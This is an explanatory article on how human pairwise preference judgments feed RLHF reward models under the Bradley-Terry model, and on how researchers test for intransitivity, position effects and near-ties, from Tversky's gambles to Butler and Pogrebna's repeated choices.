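# Intransitivity, position effects and near-ties in human pairwise preference judgments

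## How pairwise judgments are collected and turned into a reward model

A pairwise judgment is a person's choice of the better of two options. Psychologists have used these judgments since the 1920s to measure how heavy a weight feels or how good a piece of handwriting looks, and companies use them to test products. More recently, AI developers have collected very large numbers of them to train chatbots.

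A person comparing options in pairs may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, which makes the judgments intransitive. They may also favour an option because it came first (a position effect), or have to pick a winner between two options that seem equally good (a near-tie). These problems matter for chatbots because developers use the judgments to fit a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single number and learns to give preferred answers higher numbers. In the usual process, described in Lambert's handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This last step can pass the reward model's errors about people's preferences on to the chatbot.

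### The labelling task

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one such task, designed to test whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and paid 14 dollars an hour for about half an hour's work. Each participant supplied recent queries from their own ChatGPT history. For each query, a language model wrote two answers, one with access to the participant's personal details and one without. The participant saw the query with Response A and Response B side by side and picked one of five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. They could also explain the choice in a notes field. After discarding incomplete pairs and careless work, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people, and 148 of these judgments (18%) were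 "about the same".

Other projects vary almost every part of this procedure. Annotators, the people who give the judgments, usually work on prompts that somebody else wrote. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which made every comparison a forced choice. According to the passages quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic then dropped the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and weighted the rest equally. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons and asked annotators to grade each one on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous chatbot answers, offers a tie button. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with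 human feedback*, had annotators rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields 36 pairs from a ranking of nine.

The record used to train the reward model usually contains much less information than the annotator saw on screen. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives the standard form, which is a prompt, two answers and a label of 1 or 0. Most pairs get only one label. MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), is an exception, with four annotations per comparison. A single label cannot show whether the annotator would have chosen the same answer the next day.

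### Why comparisons rather than scores

A score from 1 to 5 is simpler to ask for, but it is only useful if the annotator applies the same standard to the first item and the four-hundredth. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) contrasts this demand with pairwise comparison, where the annotator only has to decide which of two dialogues is better. Different people also use the scale differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. In an influential early experiment, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

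The older survey literature is less one-sided. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites a study from 1985 that found rankings and ratings captured overall preference about equally well, and one from 2000 that found forced-choice rankings separated the items better.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because the same experts both rated and compared the same Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, rated 150 works on five qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (where 0 is no agreement and 1 is identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised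 the numbers. However, these rankings were built from hundreds of comparisons per expert, so the results do not measure how repeatable a single comparison is, and a single comparison is what a reward model typically gets.

Pairwise comparisons don't measure quality on an absolute scale, so the preferred answer may still be bad if the other one was worse.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the training loss

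To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Almost all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

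The Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent form in log-odds that is often easier to work with. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even split has log-odds of zero. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1, the odds are e, or about 2.72, to 1, and the predicted choice rate for A is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

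*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) proposed a different model, in which the strength of the impression each option makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the person picks the option that makes the stronger impression at the time. The model uses this normal curve instead of the logistic one. In its general form, it also lets some options vary more than others and lets the two impressions in a pair rise and fall together.

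Fitting a reward model means searching for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For one labelled pair it is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Reward gap, A minus B | Odds of choosing A | Predicted choice rate for A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
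|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If a pair of responses gets 100 judgments, 73 for A and 27 for B, each judgment pulls on the gap between their rewards. Each vote for A pushes the gap up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of A, and each vote for B pushes it down in proportion to p. The two sides balance when p is 0.73, at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.99. Widening the gap to 3 would reduce the loss on the votes for A, but the loss on each vote for B would be 3.05, and the average loss would rise from 0.58 to 0.86. The reward gap therefore reflects how lopsided the votes are, and the minority votes keep it finite.

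A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. In practice, its training data rarely include the same pair twice, so it has to estimate the balance of votes from similar pairs. Some developers also alter the loss. For *Llama 2*, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores, and used a larger margin when the annotator had marked a clear difference. This pushes the two scores in those pairs further apart.

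### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry model rests on a short list of assumptions when developers apply it to labels like these.

- Each answer to a prompt has one score, whatever it competes against.
- Odds multiply along a chain: the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C (the product rule).
- It makes no difference which answer the annotator sees first, or on which side of the screen.
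- Every comparison has a winner, so there are no ties.
- Labels are independent, so the error in one has no connection with the error in another.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if each answer can be given a positive number such that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. Because (a/b) × (b/c) = a/c, the odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, the odds in each of those pairs are e, or about 2.72. The odds of A over C must therefore be e², or about 7.39, which means A is chosen over C 88% of the time.

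Pairwise comparisons taken from the same ranking are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues found that they were strongly correlated. When they shuffled the comparisons into the dataset as separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead. A strict ranking also cannot contain a loop, so data collected this way will look perfectly transitive even if the annotators would have chosen intransitively when judging the pairs one at a time. Loops also cannot appear when each prompt has only two answers.

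Random error is missing from the list because the formula already allows for it, so an inconsistent judgment does not by itself violate the model. At a gap of 1, the person is expected to choose the lower-scored answer 27% of the time. Someone who behaved exactly as the formula describes would repeat their own choice on such a pair only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If three answers had scores spaced one point apart, a single round of the three comparisons would produce a circular triad (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) about 13% of the time.

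Annotators do not always repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants rejudged a total of 75 pairs after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% for pairs they had first rated "much better" and 59% for those rated "slightly better". The 68% figure is consistent with Bradley-Terry. If every pair had the same choice probability, it would correspond to choosing the favoured answer 80% of the time, or a reward gap of about 1.4. This conversion is rough because the sample is small and a switch to "about the same" counted as not agreeing.

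The formula implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted this because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of choosing either option at 95%.

A violation is a pattern that this kind of error cannot explain. Suppose that over many repetitions a person chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so the product rule requires odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, which means choosing A about 94% of the time. If the person instead chooses C over A 80% of the time, no set of scores will fit. Weaker departures are also possible, because transitivity comes in several grades and the product rule is a strict one.

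### Three kinds of inconsistency, and disagreement between people

A renter is comparing three flats. Flat B is slightly larger and slightly more expensive than flat A, and flat C is slightly larger and slightly more expensive than flat B. She chooses B over A and C over B because the extra room seems worth the small increase in rent. But when she compares A with C directly, she finds the difference in rent too large and chooses A. If she would make the same choices every time, her preferences are intransitive, and the assumption that each option has one score is false.

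A position effect could lead a man who tastes two colas to prefer whichever he tastes first. If a friend secretly swaps the glasses, he prefers the first again, even though it is now the other brand. The basic formula can only treat this change of brand as chance, unless the analyst adds a term for order.

In a near-tie, a rater who has to choose may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. The Bradley-Terry model handles this quite well by giving the two options nearly equal scores and predicting a split close to 50-50. But it doesn't allow for the answer "I see no difference". Developers may delete such answers, count them as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, or use an extended formula with a third outcome.

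All of this concerns one person's judgments, but people can also disagree with each other even when each is perfectly consistent. For example, each person in one group of 100 annotators might pick A with probability 73%, while in a second group of 100, 73 people always pick A and 27 always pick B. The expected vote is 73 to 27 in both groups, which gives the same fitted reward gap. Only a retest would distinguish the groups, because members of the first would repeat their choice 61% of the time and members of the second always would.

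Thurstone distinguished between a single observer who judges each pair many times and a group whose members judge each pair once. His law applied first to the single observer. Extending it to a group required a further assumption, which he thought safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) likewise lists intransitivity and differences between annotators as two separate ways in which the Bradley-Terry assumption fails.

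Published agreement rates do not show whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because they make mistakes. The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Differences in taste could explain the disagreements, but annotators with identical tastes would agree about as often if each independently picked the better answer about 84% of the time.

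Pooling judgments from several people can create a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

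## What counts as an intransitive judgment

The renter who chose flat B over A, C over B and A over C produced a circular triad, the smallest set of choices that could reveal an intransitive preference. It is weak evidence, because someone with a transitive ranking can produce the same triad by making one mistake. Researchers therefore use several stricter standards. One requires the same person to repeat the same triad. Others rely on choice rates, meaning how often people choose A over B when they face that pair many times.

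### Counting circular triads

Three options make three pairs, and the three answers can combine in eight ways. Six fit a ranking. The other two are the forward loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) and the reverse loop (B over A, C over B, A over C). Someone who chooses by coin toss gives all eight combinations equally often, so a quarter of their triads are circular. The general formula in Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, gives the same proportion of circular triads for coin-toss choices among any number of options.

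Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, used the number of circular triads to measure how consistent a judge is. When a judge has compared every pair among n options, the number T depends only on how many comparisons each option won:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2,

where s is an option's number of wins and the sum runs over all the options. The first term is the total number of triads. The sum counts the transitive ones, because in a transitive triad exactly one option beats both of the others, and an option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads.

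Suppose a taster compares five soups in all ten pairs, and the soups win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 times. Nine of the ten triads are transitive, because the soup with four wins beats both others in six triads and the soup with three wins beats both others in three more. The remaining triad is circular and consists of the three soups with one win each.

The coefficient of consistence puts this count on a scale from 0 to 1:

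ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T_max, the largest possible number of circular triads, is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five soups the maximum is 5, so the taster scores 0.8. A judge with no circular triads scores 1.

The coefficient ζ is hard to interpret without the number of options. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that ζ equals 1 minus the product of the share of triads that are circular and a factor that rises towards 4 as options are added. If every judgment were a coin flip, a quarter of triads would be circular on average, and ζ would average 0.75 for three options, 0.5 for five and 0.25 for ten. A ζ of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with five options but well above it with ten.

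The number of circular triads is also a poor measure of how far a judge is from having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one circular triad, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100. In either case, reversing that one answer would restore a perfect ranking.

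### Loops without cyclic preferences

Bradley-Terry choices produce plenty of circular triads on their own. Suppose a person chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pair, so the product rule gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. If the three answers are independent, the chances of a loop are

- forward: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 = 11%
- reverse: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 = 11%

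About 22% of triads are circular, even though the three scores are in a clear order and nobody has a cyclic preference. That is close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. The share falls as the scores move further apart, and was 13% in the earlier example, where they were one point apart.

Asking the same person all three questions again is a stricter check. In the 60% example, the person would make the same loop in both rounds about 2.5% of the time, and a coin-tosser would do so about 3% of the time. Real people can repeat loops far more often. In one set of three gambles analysed in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020), 26 of 100 people made the same loop twice and nobody made the opposite loop twice. The 2.5% and 3% figures assume that people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers an accidental loop may repeat it to be consistent,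 so experimenters put unrelated questions in between.

### Rules for choice rates

With enough judgments per pair, researchers can use choice rates instead of single answers. The usual transitivity rules vary in strictness, but all apply when a person or group chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** they choose A over C at least half the time.
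- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** they choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B, and at least as often as they choose B over C.
- **The product rule:** the odds multiply along the chain, as Bradley-Terry requires.

Data that satisfy the product rule also satisfy the other two, but the reverse is not always true. Breaking the weak rule is the most serious failure because the majority choices then form a loop. Breaking only the product rule may just mean that the margin by which A beats C differs slightly from the one the rule requires.

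The table holds the preference rates for A over B and B over C at 60% and varies the third rate. Its last two columns give the share of triads that would form each loop if the answers were independent. The triangle inequality is a separate test, explained below.

| A over C | Weak rule | Strong rule | Product rule | Triangle inequality | Forward loops | Reverse loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
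| 69% | passes | passes | passes | passes | 11% | 11% |
| 65% | passes | passes | fails | passes | 13% | 10% |
| 55% | passes | fails | fails | passes | 16% | 9% |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails | passes | 22% | 6% |
| 15% | fails | fails | fails | fails | 31% | 2% |

The total share of circular triads rises only from 22% in the first row to 28% in the fourth, where the majority choices already form a cycle. The raw count of circular triads is therefore an insensitive test for a cycle in the majority choices.

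Small samples make the weak rule hard to test when choice rates are close to 50%. Someone who really chooses A over C 55% of the time will pick C more often than A in about a quarter of all sets of 20 judgments. If three options are exactly equal in appeal and each pair gets an odd number of independent judgments, each majority is equally likely to go either way, so a quarter of such triads will show a majority cycle, however many judgments the researcher collects.

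Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, explain why data can break the product rule without containing a cycle. They split a set of preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that runs in a circle. In their three-option example, applied to log-odds, the ranked part adds 1 to the log-odds of A over B, 1 to B over C and 2 to A over C. The circular part adds an amount c to the first two and subtracts c from the third. Any c above zero breaks the product rule, but the strong rule holds while c is below 0.5 and the weak rule while c is below 2. At c = 1, the person chooses A over B and B over C 88% of the time each, but A over C only 73% of the time, which breaks the strong rule but not the weak one.

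A moderate grade essentially requires that, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as the lower of those two win rates. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proves that this condition characterises models in which a choice depends on the difference in value between two options divided by a measure of how different they are in kind. Under such a model, similar options are easy to compare, so even a small difference in value can produce a lopsided vote.

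Votes on chatbots can break the product rule without forming a loop. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%.

Uneven attention can have a similar effect. In an example from Xing (2026), *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, A is better than B by the same amount that B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. At one setting, people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 60%. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the rates break both the strong rule and the product rule.

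Xing also gives a version of the product rule that works for loops of any length. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the rates exactly if and only if, around every loop in the data, the log-odds of choosing each option over the next sum to zero. In the 60%, 60%, 69% case, the log-odds are 0.41, 0.41 and −0.81, which cancel apart from rounding. The last is negative because the loop runs from C back to A. If every pair has been compared, checking the triads is enough.

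A judge can look much more consistent under the weak rule than under the strong rule. For comparison with people, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI judge satisfied the weak rule in 98% of triples but the strong rule in only 80%. The judge's coefficient of consistence over 80 responses was 0.97.

### Mixtures of rankings

All of these rules can fail when a person has a sensible ranking at every moment but the ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This breaks the weak rule. It happens because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her rankings on those days are ABC,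 BCA and CAB.

The triangle inequality tests whether choice rates could come from a mixture of rankings like hers. For any three options,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The forward loop consists of three statements: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any strict ranking makes at least one of them true and at least one false, so for any mix of strict rankings, the three choice rates must add up to between 1 and 2. The adviser passes because her rates add up to exactly 2.

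Another adviser in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. He passes the weak rule but fails the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If his choices came from changing rankings alone, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the other, but data that pass the strong rule always satisfy the triangle inequality. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) notes that, for up to five options, satisfying every triangle inequality guarantees that some mixture of strict rankings fits the forced-choice rates.

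Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, objects that the triangle inequality does not account for mistakes. Suppose a person always ranks A above B above C, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on A versus B and on B versus C, and 30% of the time on A versus C. The forward-loop rates (A over B, B over C, C over A) are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. They add up to 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2, so the person fails the test despite having one fixed ranking.

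A group can also pass these tests when every member has cyclic preferences. If half of the group always makes the forward loop and the other half always makes the reverse loop, every pair splits 50-50, which satisfies the weak rule, the strong rule, the product rule and the triangle inequality. Researchers therefore cannot tell from choice rates alone whether individual preferences are transitive. They need to know which answers came from the same person.

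### The direction of the loop

Another test compares how often the two loops occur. Under Bradley-Terry they are always equally likely. If a, b and c are the exponentials of the three scores, the chance of choosing A over B is a/(a + b), and similarly for the other pairs. The chance of the forward loop is

[a/(a + b)] × [b/(b + c)] × [c/(c + a)].

For the reverse loop, the numerators are b, c and a, and the denominators are the same, so both products equal abc divided by (a + b)(b + c)(c + a). In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) prove the converse, that if the two directions are equally likely around every loop in the data, some set of scores fits the choice rates, even when some pairs were never compared.

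If many people independently judge the same three options and 100 of them produce loops, Bradley-Terry predicts that the loops will split about 50-50 between the two directions. Under that model, a split of 65-35 or wider would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries, so it suggests a systematic cycle rather than the kind of noise Bradley-Terry assumes.

Other kinds of noise can make one loop more common than the other. Suppose a person always ranks A, B, C in that order but answers wrongly 10% of the time on every pair. The forward loop requires one mistake, on A and C, and occurs 8.1% of the time. The reverse loop requires two mistakes and occurs 0.9% of the time, so the forward loop is nine times as common even though the person's preferences are perfectly transitive. Comparing directions also ignores how rare loops are overall. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative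 forced choice data* points out that a theory predicting the forward loop can pass this test even if hardly anyone makes that loop, as long as the reverse loop is even rarer.

Repeating the comparisons helps to separate these explanations. The person who ranks A, B, C and errs on 10% of judgments would produce the forward loop in two rounds out of two less than 1% of the time. Someone whose preferences are cyclic, with the same error rate, would do so 53% of the time.

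Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses this difference. It assumes that a person's real preferences stay fixed within a short session, so any change of answer comes from a mistake. If e is the error rate for a pair, the person's two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). If people reverse 18% of their answers to a pair, the estimated error rate is 10%. With an error rate for each pair, the model can estimate how many people hold each possible pattern of preferences, including the two loops.

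Regenwetter and colleagues are sceptical of treating all variation as error. On that view, someone who picks each of two options about half the time has an error rate close to 50%, and the researchers find it more natural to say that this person's preference changes. The true-and-error model allows preferences to change between sessions, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens within a session, and a reversed answer looks the same whether the person made a mistake or changed their mind.

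### Position habits and pooled answers

Repeating the questions does not help if the person repeats the same habit each time. Suppose someone always picks the option shown first, and the pairs appear as A-B, B-C and C-A. They choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a loop, and they will repeat it whenever the pairs appear in that arrangement. If the last pair appears as A-C instead, the same habit produces the ranking A, B, C.

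A mild habit of picking the first option is enough to produce a false result on the direction test. If three options are equally good and a person picks the first one 60% of the time, the arrangement A-B, B-C, C-A produces forward loops 22% of the time and reverse loops 6% of the time, the same rates as in the 40% row of the table. Showing every pair in both orders reveals the habit, because the loop changes direction when the options swap places. Randomising the order removes the excess in one direction, but the choices of a person who always picks the first option are then random, and a quarter of their triads are still circular.

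Experiments with AI judges suggest how much position effects can contribute to intransitivity. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), at most 1.7% of triads were circular after the researchers removed verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a smaller effect. Switching positions reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% for stronger judges, and some loops remained even among verdicts that did not depend on position.

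Pooling answers from different people can create an even stronger false appearance of intransitivity. The three people in the earlier example, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, produce the same majorities as the adviser. If a researcher takes each of the three answers from a randomly chosen member of this group, the forward loop appears eight times as often as the reverse loop (8/27, or 30%, versus 1/27, or 4%), although all three people are transitive. Counting triads within each person's own answers would give zero loops. For the adviser, the researcher would also need to separate the answers by day.

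## How often individual people choose in cycles

Pooled choices can form a cycle even if every participant has a consistent ranking, so they can hide what individuals do. This was already a problem in one of the earliest experiments on cycles, published by the mathematician Kenneth May in 1954, in which people chose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe the result as a cycle in the pooled choices, but Regenwetter and colleagues list the study among those that counted individual participants' cycles. Each participant made each comparison only once, so nobody can tell which individual cycles were mistakes.

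### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, put the same questions to the same people many times. He used five gambles, each offering a chance to win a single sum of money, and showed the chance of winning as a slice of a wheel. Regenwetter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with these values, which update the prizes to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
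|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 (29%) | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| B | 8/24 (33%) | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| C | 9/24 (38%) | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| D | 10/24 (42%) | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| E | 11/24 (46%) | $22.40 | $10.27 |

The chances of winning in neighbouring gambles differ by only about 4 percentage points, which is hard to see on a wheel. A person may treat them as equal and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the chances in A and E differ by 17 points, which is too much to ignore, so the person chooses E over A and completes a cycle.

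*Violations of transitive preference* (2024) compares this explanation with the additive difference model, in which people compare two options one feature at a time, weigh every difference and add up the results. Suppose each step up in the prize counts 1 point in favour of a gamble, while being n steps behind on the chance of winning counts 0.4 × n² points against it. A then beats B by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points, and each later gamble beats the next by the same margin. But A loses to E, because 4 − 0.4 × 4² = −2.4. The cycle arises because the penalty grows faster than the difference in the chance of winning. If both features counted in proportion to the difference, the person's choices would be transitive.

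Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each compared all ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between. Almost all broke weak stochastic transitivity at least once, and Tversky concluded that people can choose in predictable, consistent cycles.

### The case for changing rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues dispute that conclusion. Tversky's participants could have switched between different rankings, each of them transitive, so the researchers checked whether each participant's choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality.

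Six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside the limits, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Since Tversky had picked these eight for their apparent cycles, one significant result is weak evidence of cyclic choice. Iverson and Falmagne had similarly found in 1985 that only one of the violations of the weak rule was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky's experiment as a demonstration of intransitive or irrational choice.

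They also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled choices from other experiments. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. We can learn little about individuals from this result, because opposite cycles cancel out in pooled answers.

Their own experiment provides better evidence. They recruited 18 students without screening and had them compare three sets of five gambles, again 20 times per pair. One set was Tversky's, another had cash prizes with equal average payouts, and the third offered gift certificates for things like coffee or film rentals. Only one student significantly failed the test, on both sets of cash gambles. There were therefore two failures in 54 tests, and chance alone would produce two or three.

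Based on the counts in the paper, the students still made cycles in about 11% of triads for the cash gambles and 3% for the gift certificates. Several students made more cycles than the one who failed the test, but their choice rates were consistent with changing rankings.

People may have cyclic preferences even when this test finds none. In simulations, it detected 77% of randomly generated choice rates that no mixture of rankings could produce. But it can miss a person whose preferences are cyclic only some of the time, because their other choices may bring the overall rates back within the limits.

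### Estimating preferences from repeated answers

Birnbaum looks at whole patterns of answers instead of choice rates. His true-and-error model treats any reversal within a short session as a mistake.

1. Ask every question twice in the same session, with other questions in between.
2. Estimate the error rate for each pair. Suppose that 46 of 100 people choose A both times, 22 choose B both times and 32 switch. Setting the expected share of switches, 2e(1 − e), equal to 0.32 gives an error rate e of 20%.
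3. Estimate how many people really prefer A. If that share is p, the proportion choosing A twice should be p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e². With e at 20%, the observed 46% implies that p is 70%. The raw choice rate for A is only 62%, because errors pull it towards an even split.
4. Extend the calculation to three pairs. There are eight possible patterns of preference, two of them cyclic, and 64 possible combinations of answers over the two rounds. A computer finds the three error rates and eight shares that best reproduce the 64 counts.
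5. Fit the model again with both cyclic shares set to zero. If the fit becomes much worse, errors and transitive preferences are not enough to explain the answers.

### Gambles based on the probable winner

Data suitable for this analysis came from Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, who suspected that earlier researchers had found few real cycles because they lacked a good way to choose gambles. They took their own gambles from a mathematical paradox in which A will probably beat B, B will probably beat C, and C will probably beat A. In one set of three, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

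- **A:** 15, 15 or 3
- **B:** 10, 10 or 10
- **C:** 27, 5 or 5

A beats B whenever A pays 15, which happens two-thirds of the time. B beats C whenever C pays 5, also two-thirds of the time. C beats A whenever C pays 27 (probability 1/3) or C pays 5 and A pays 3 (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total of 5/9, or about 56%. Someone who always picks the more likely winner will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the forward loop.

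One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered the three questions for each of 11 such triples, and later answered them all again in a different order. They could not answer "no preference". At the end, each student drew one question at random and played the gamble they had chosen for real money.

Excluding one control triple, 26.5% of the sets of three answers formed a loop. That figure alone proves little, since random choices would give 25%. But the students repeated 68% of their individual choices, so they were not choosing at random. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student gave the same three answers in both rounds, and 117 of these repeated patterns were loops. Random choices would have produced about 125 repeated patterns, including about 31 loops.

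In Butler and Pogrebna's study, the students who changed their answers less often between rounds made more cycles. These 51 students averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6. If most cycles were careless mistakes, the less consistent group should have made more.

Rankings that change between questions don't explain the results well either. In the triple shown above, 26 students made the same loop twice. Even if every student drew a new ranking for each question from the mixture of rankings most likely to produce that loop, they would make it only 8/27 of the time, and about 9 students in 100 would make it twice.

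Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three gambles together. In the same triple, students chose B over C in only 36% of the paired comparisons but put B first in 48.5% of the rankings. Anyone who ranks B first must prefer it to C, so a single mixture of rankings cannot produce both figures. However, adding a third gamble may have changed how students saw the other two, in which case the two tasks measured different preferences.

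Most of the students' loops ran opposite to the direction the probable-winner rule predicts. In these reverse loops, they chose the certain 10 pounds over A, C over the certain 10 pounds, and A over C. Across the ten triples, reverse loops made up 19% of answer sets and the predicted loops 7%. Birnbaum notes that the reverse loop is more consistent with regret theory, in which a large gap between what people win and what they could have won has a disproportionately large effect on their choice.

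### How many of the loops were real

In 2020, Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model to these answers. He found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 triples, shown in the first three rows of the table. The last row is the control.

| A | B | C | Answer sets that formed a loop | Students who made the reverse loop twice | Estimated share with reverse-loop preferences (95% interval) |
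|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 3 | 10, 10, 10 | 27, 5, 5 | 59.5% | 26 of 100 | 51% (40–62%) |
| 9, 9, 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 16, 4, 4 | 29.5% | 12 of 100 | 34% (19–52%) |
| 14, 14, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 21, 6, 6 | 26.5% | 17 of 100 | 38% (24–59%) |
| 15, 15, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 3, 3 | 21% | 5 of 100 | 9% (0–17%) |
| 12, 12, 0 | 7, 7, 7 | 28, 0, 0 | 6% | 0 of 100 | 0% (0–0%) |

The estimated shares of students with cyclic preferences are larger than the shares who repeated the loop, because such a student must make all six choices without error to repeat it. In the third row, the estimated error rates for the three pairs were 10%, 11% and 24%, so the chance of six error-free choices is (0.90 × 0.89 × 0.76)², or 37%. If 38% of the students had cyclic preferences, about 14 students would repeat the loop for that reason. About one more would repeat it through error, for a total of about 15, which is close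 to the 17 observed.

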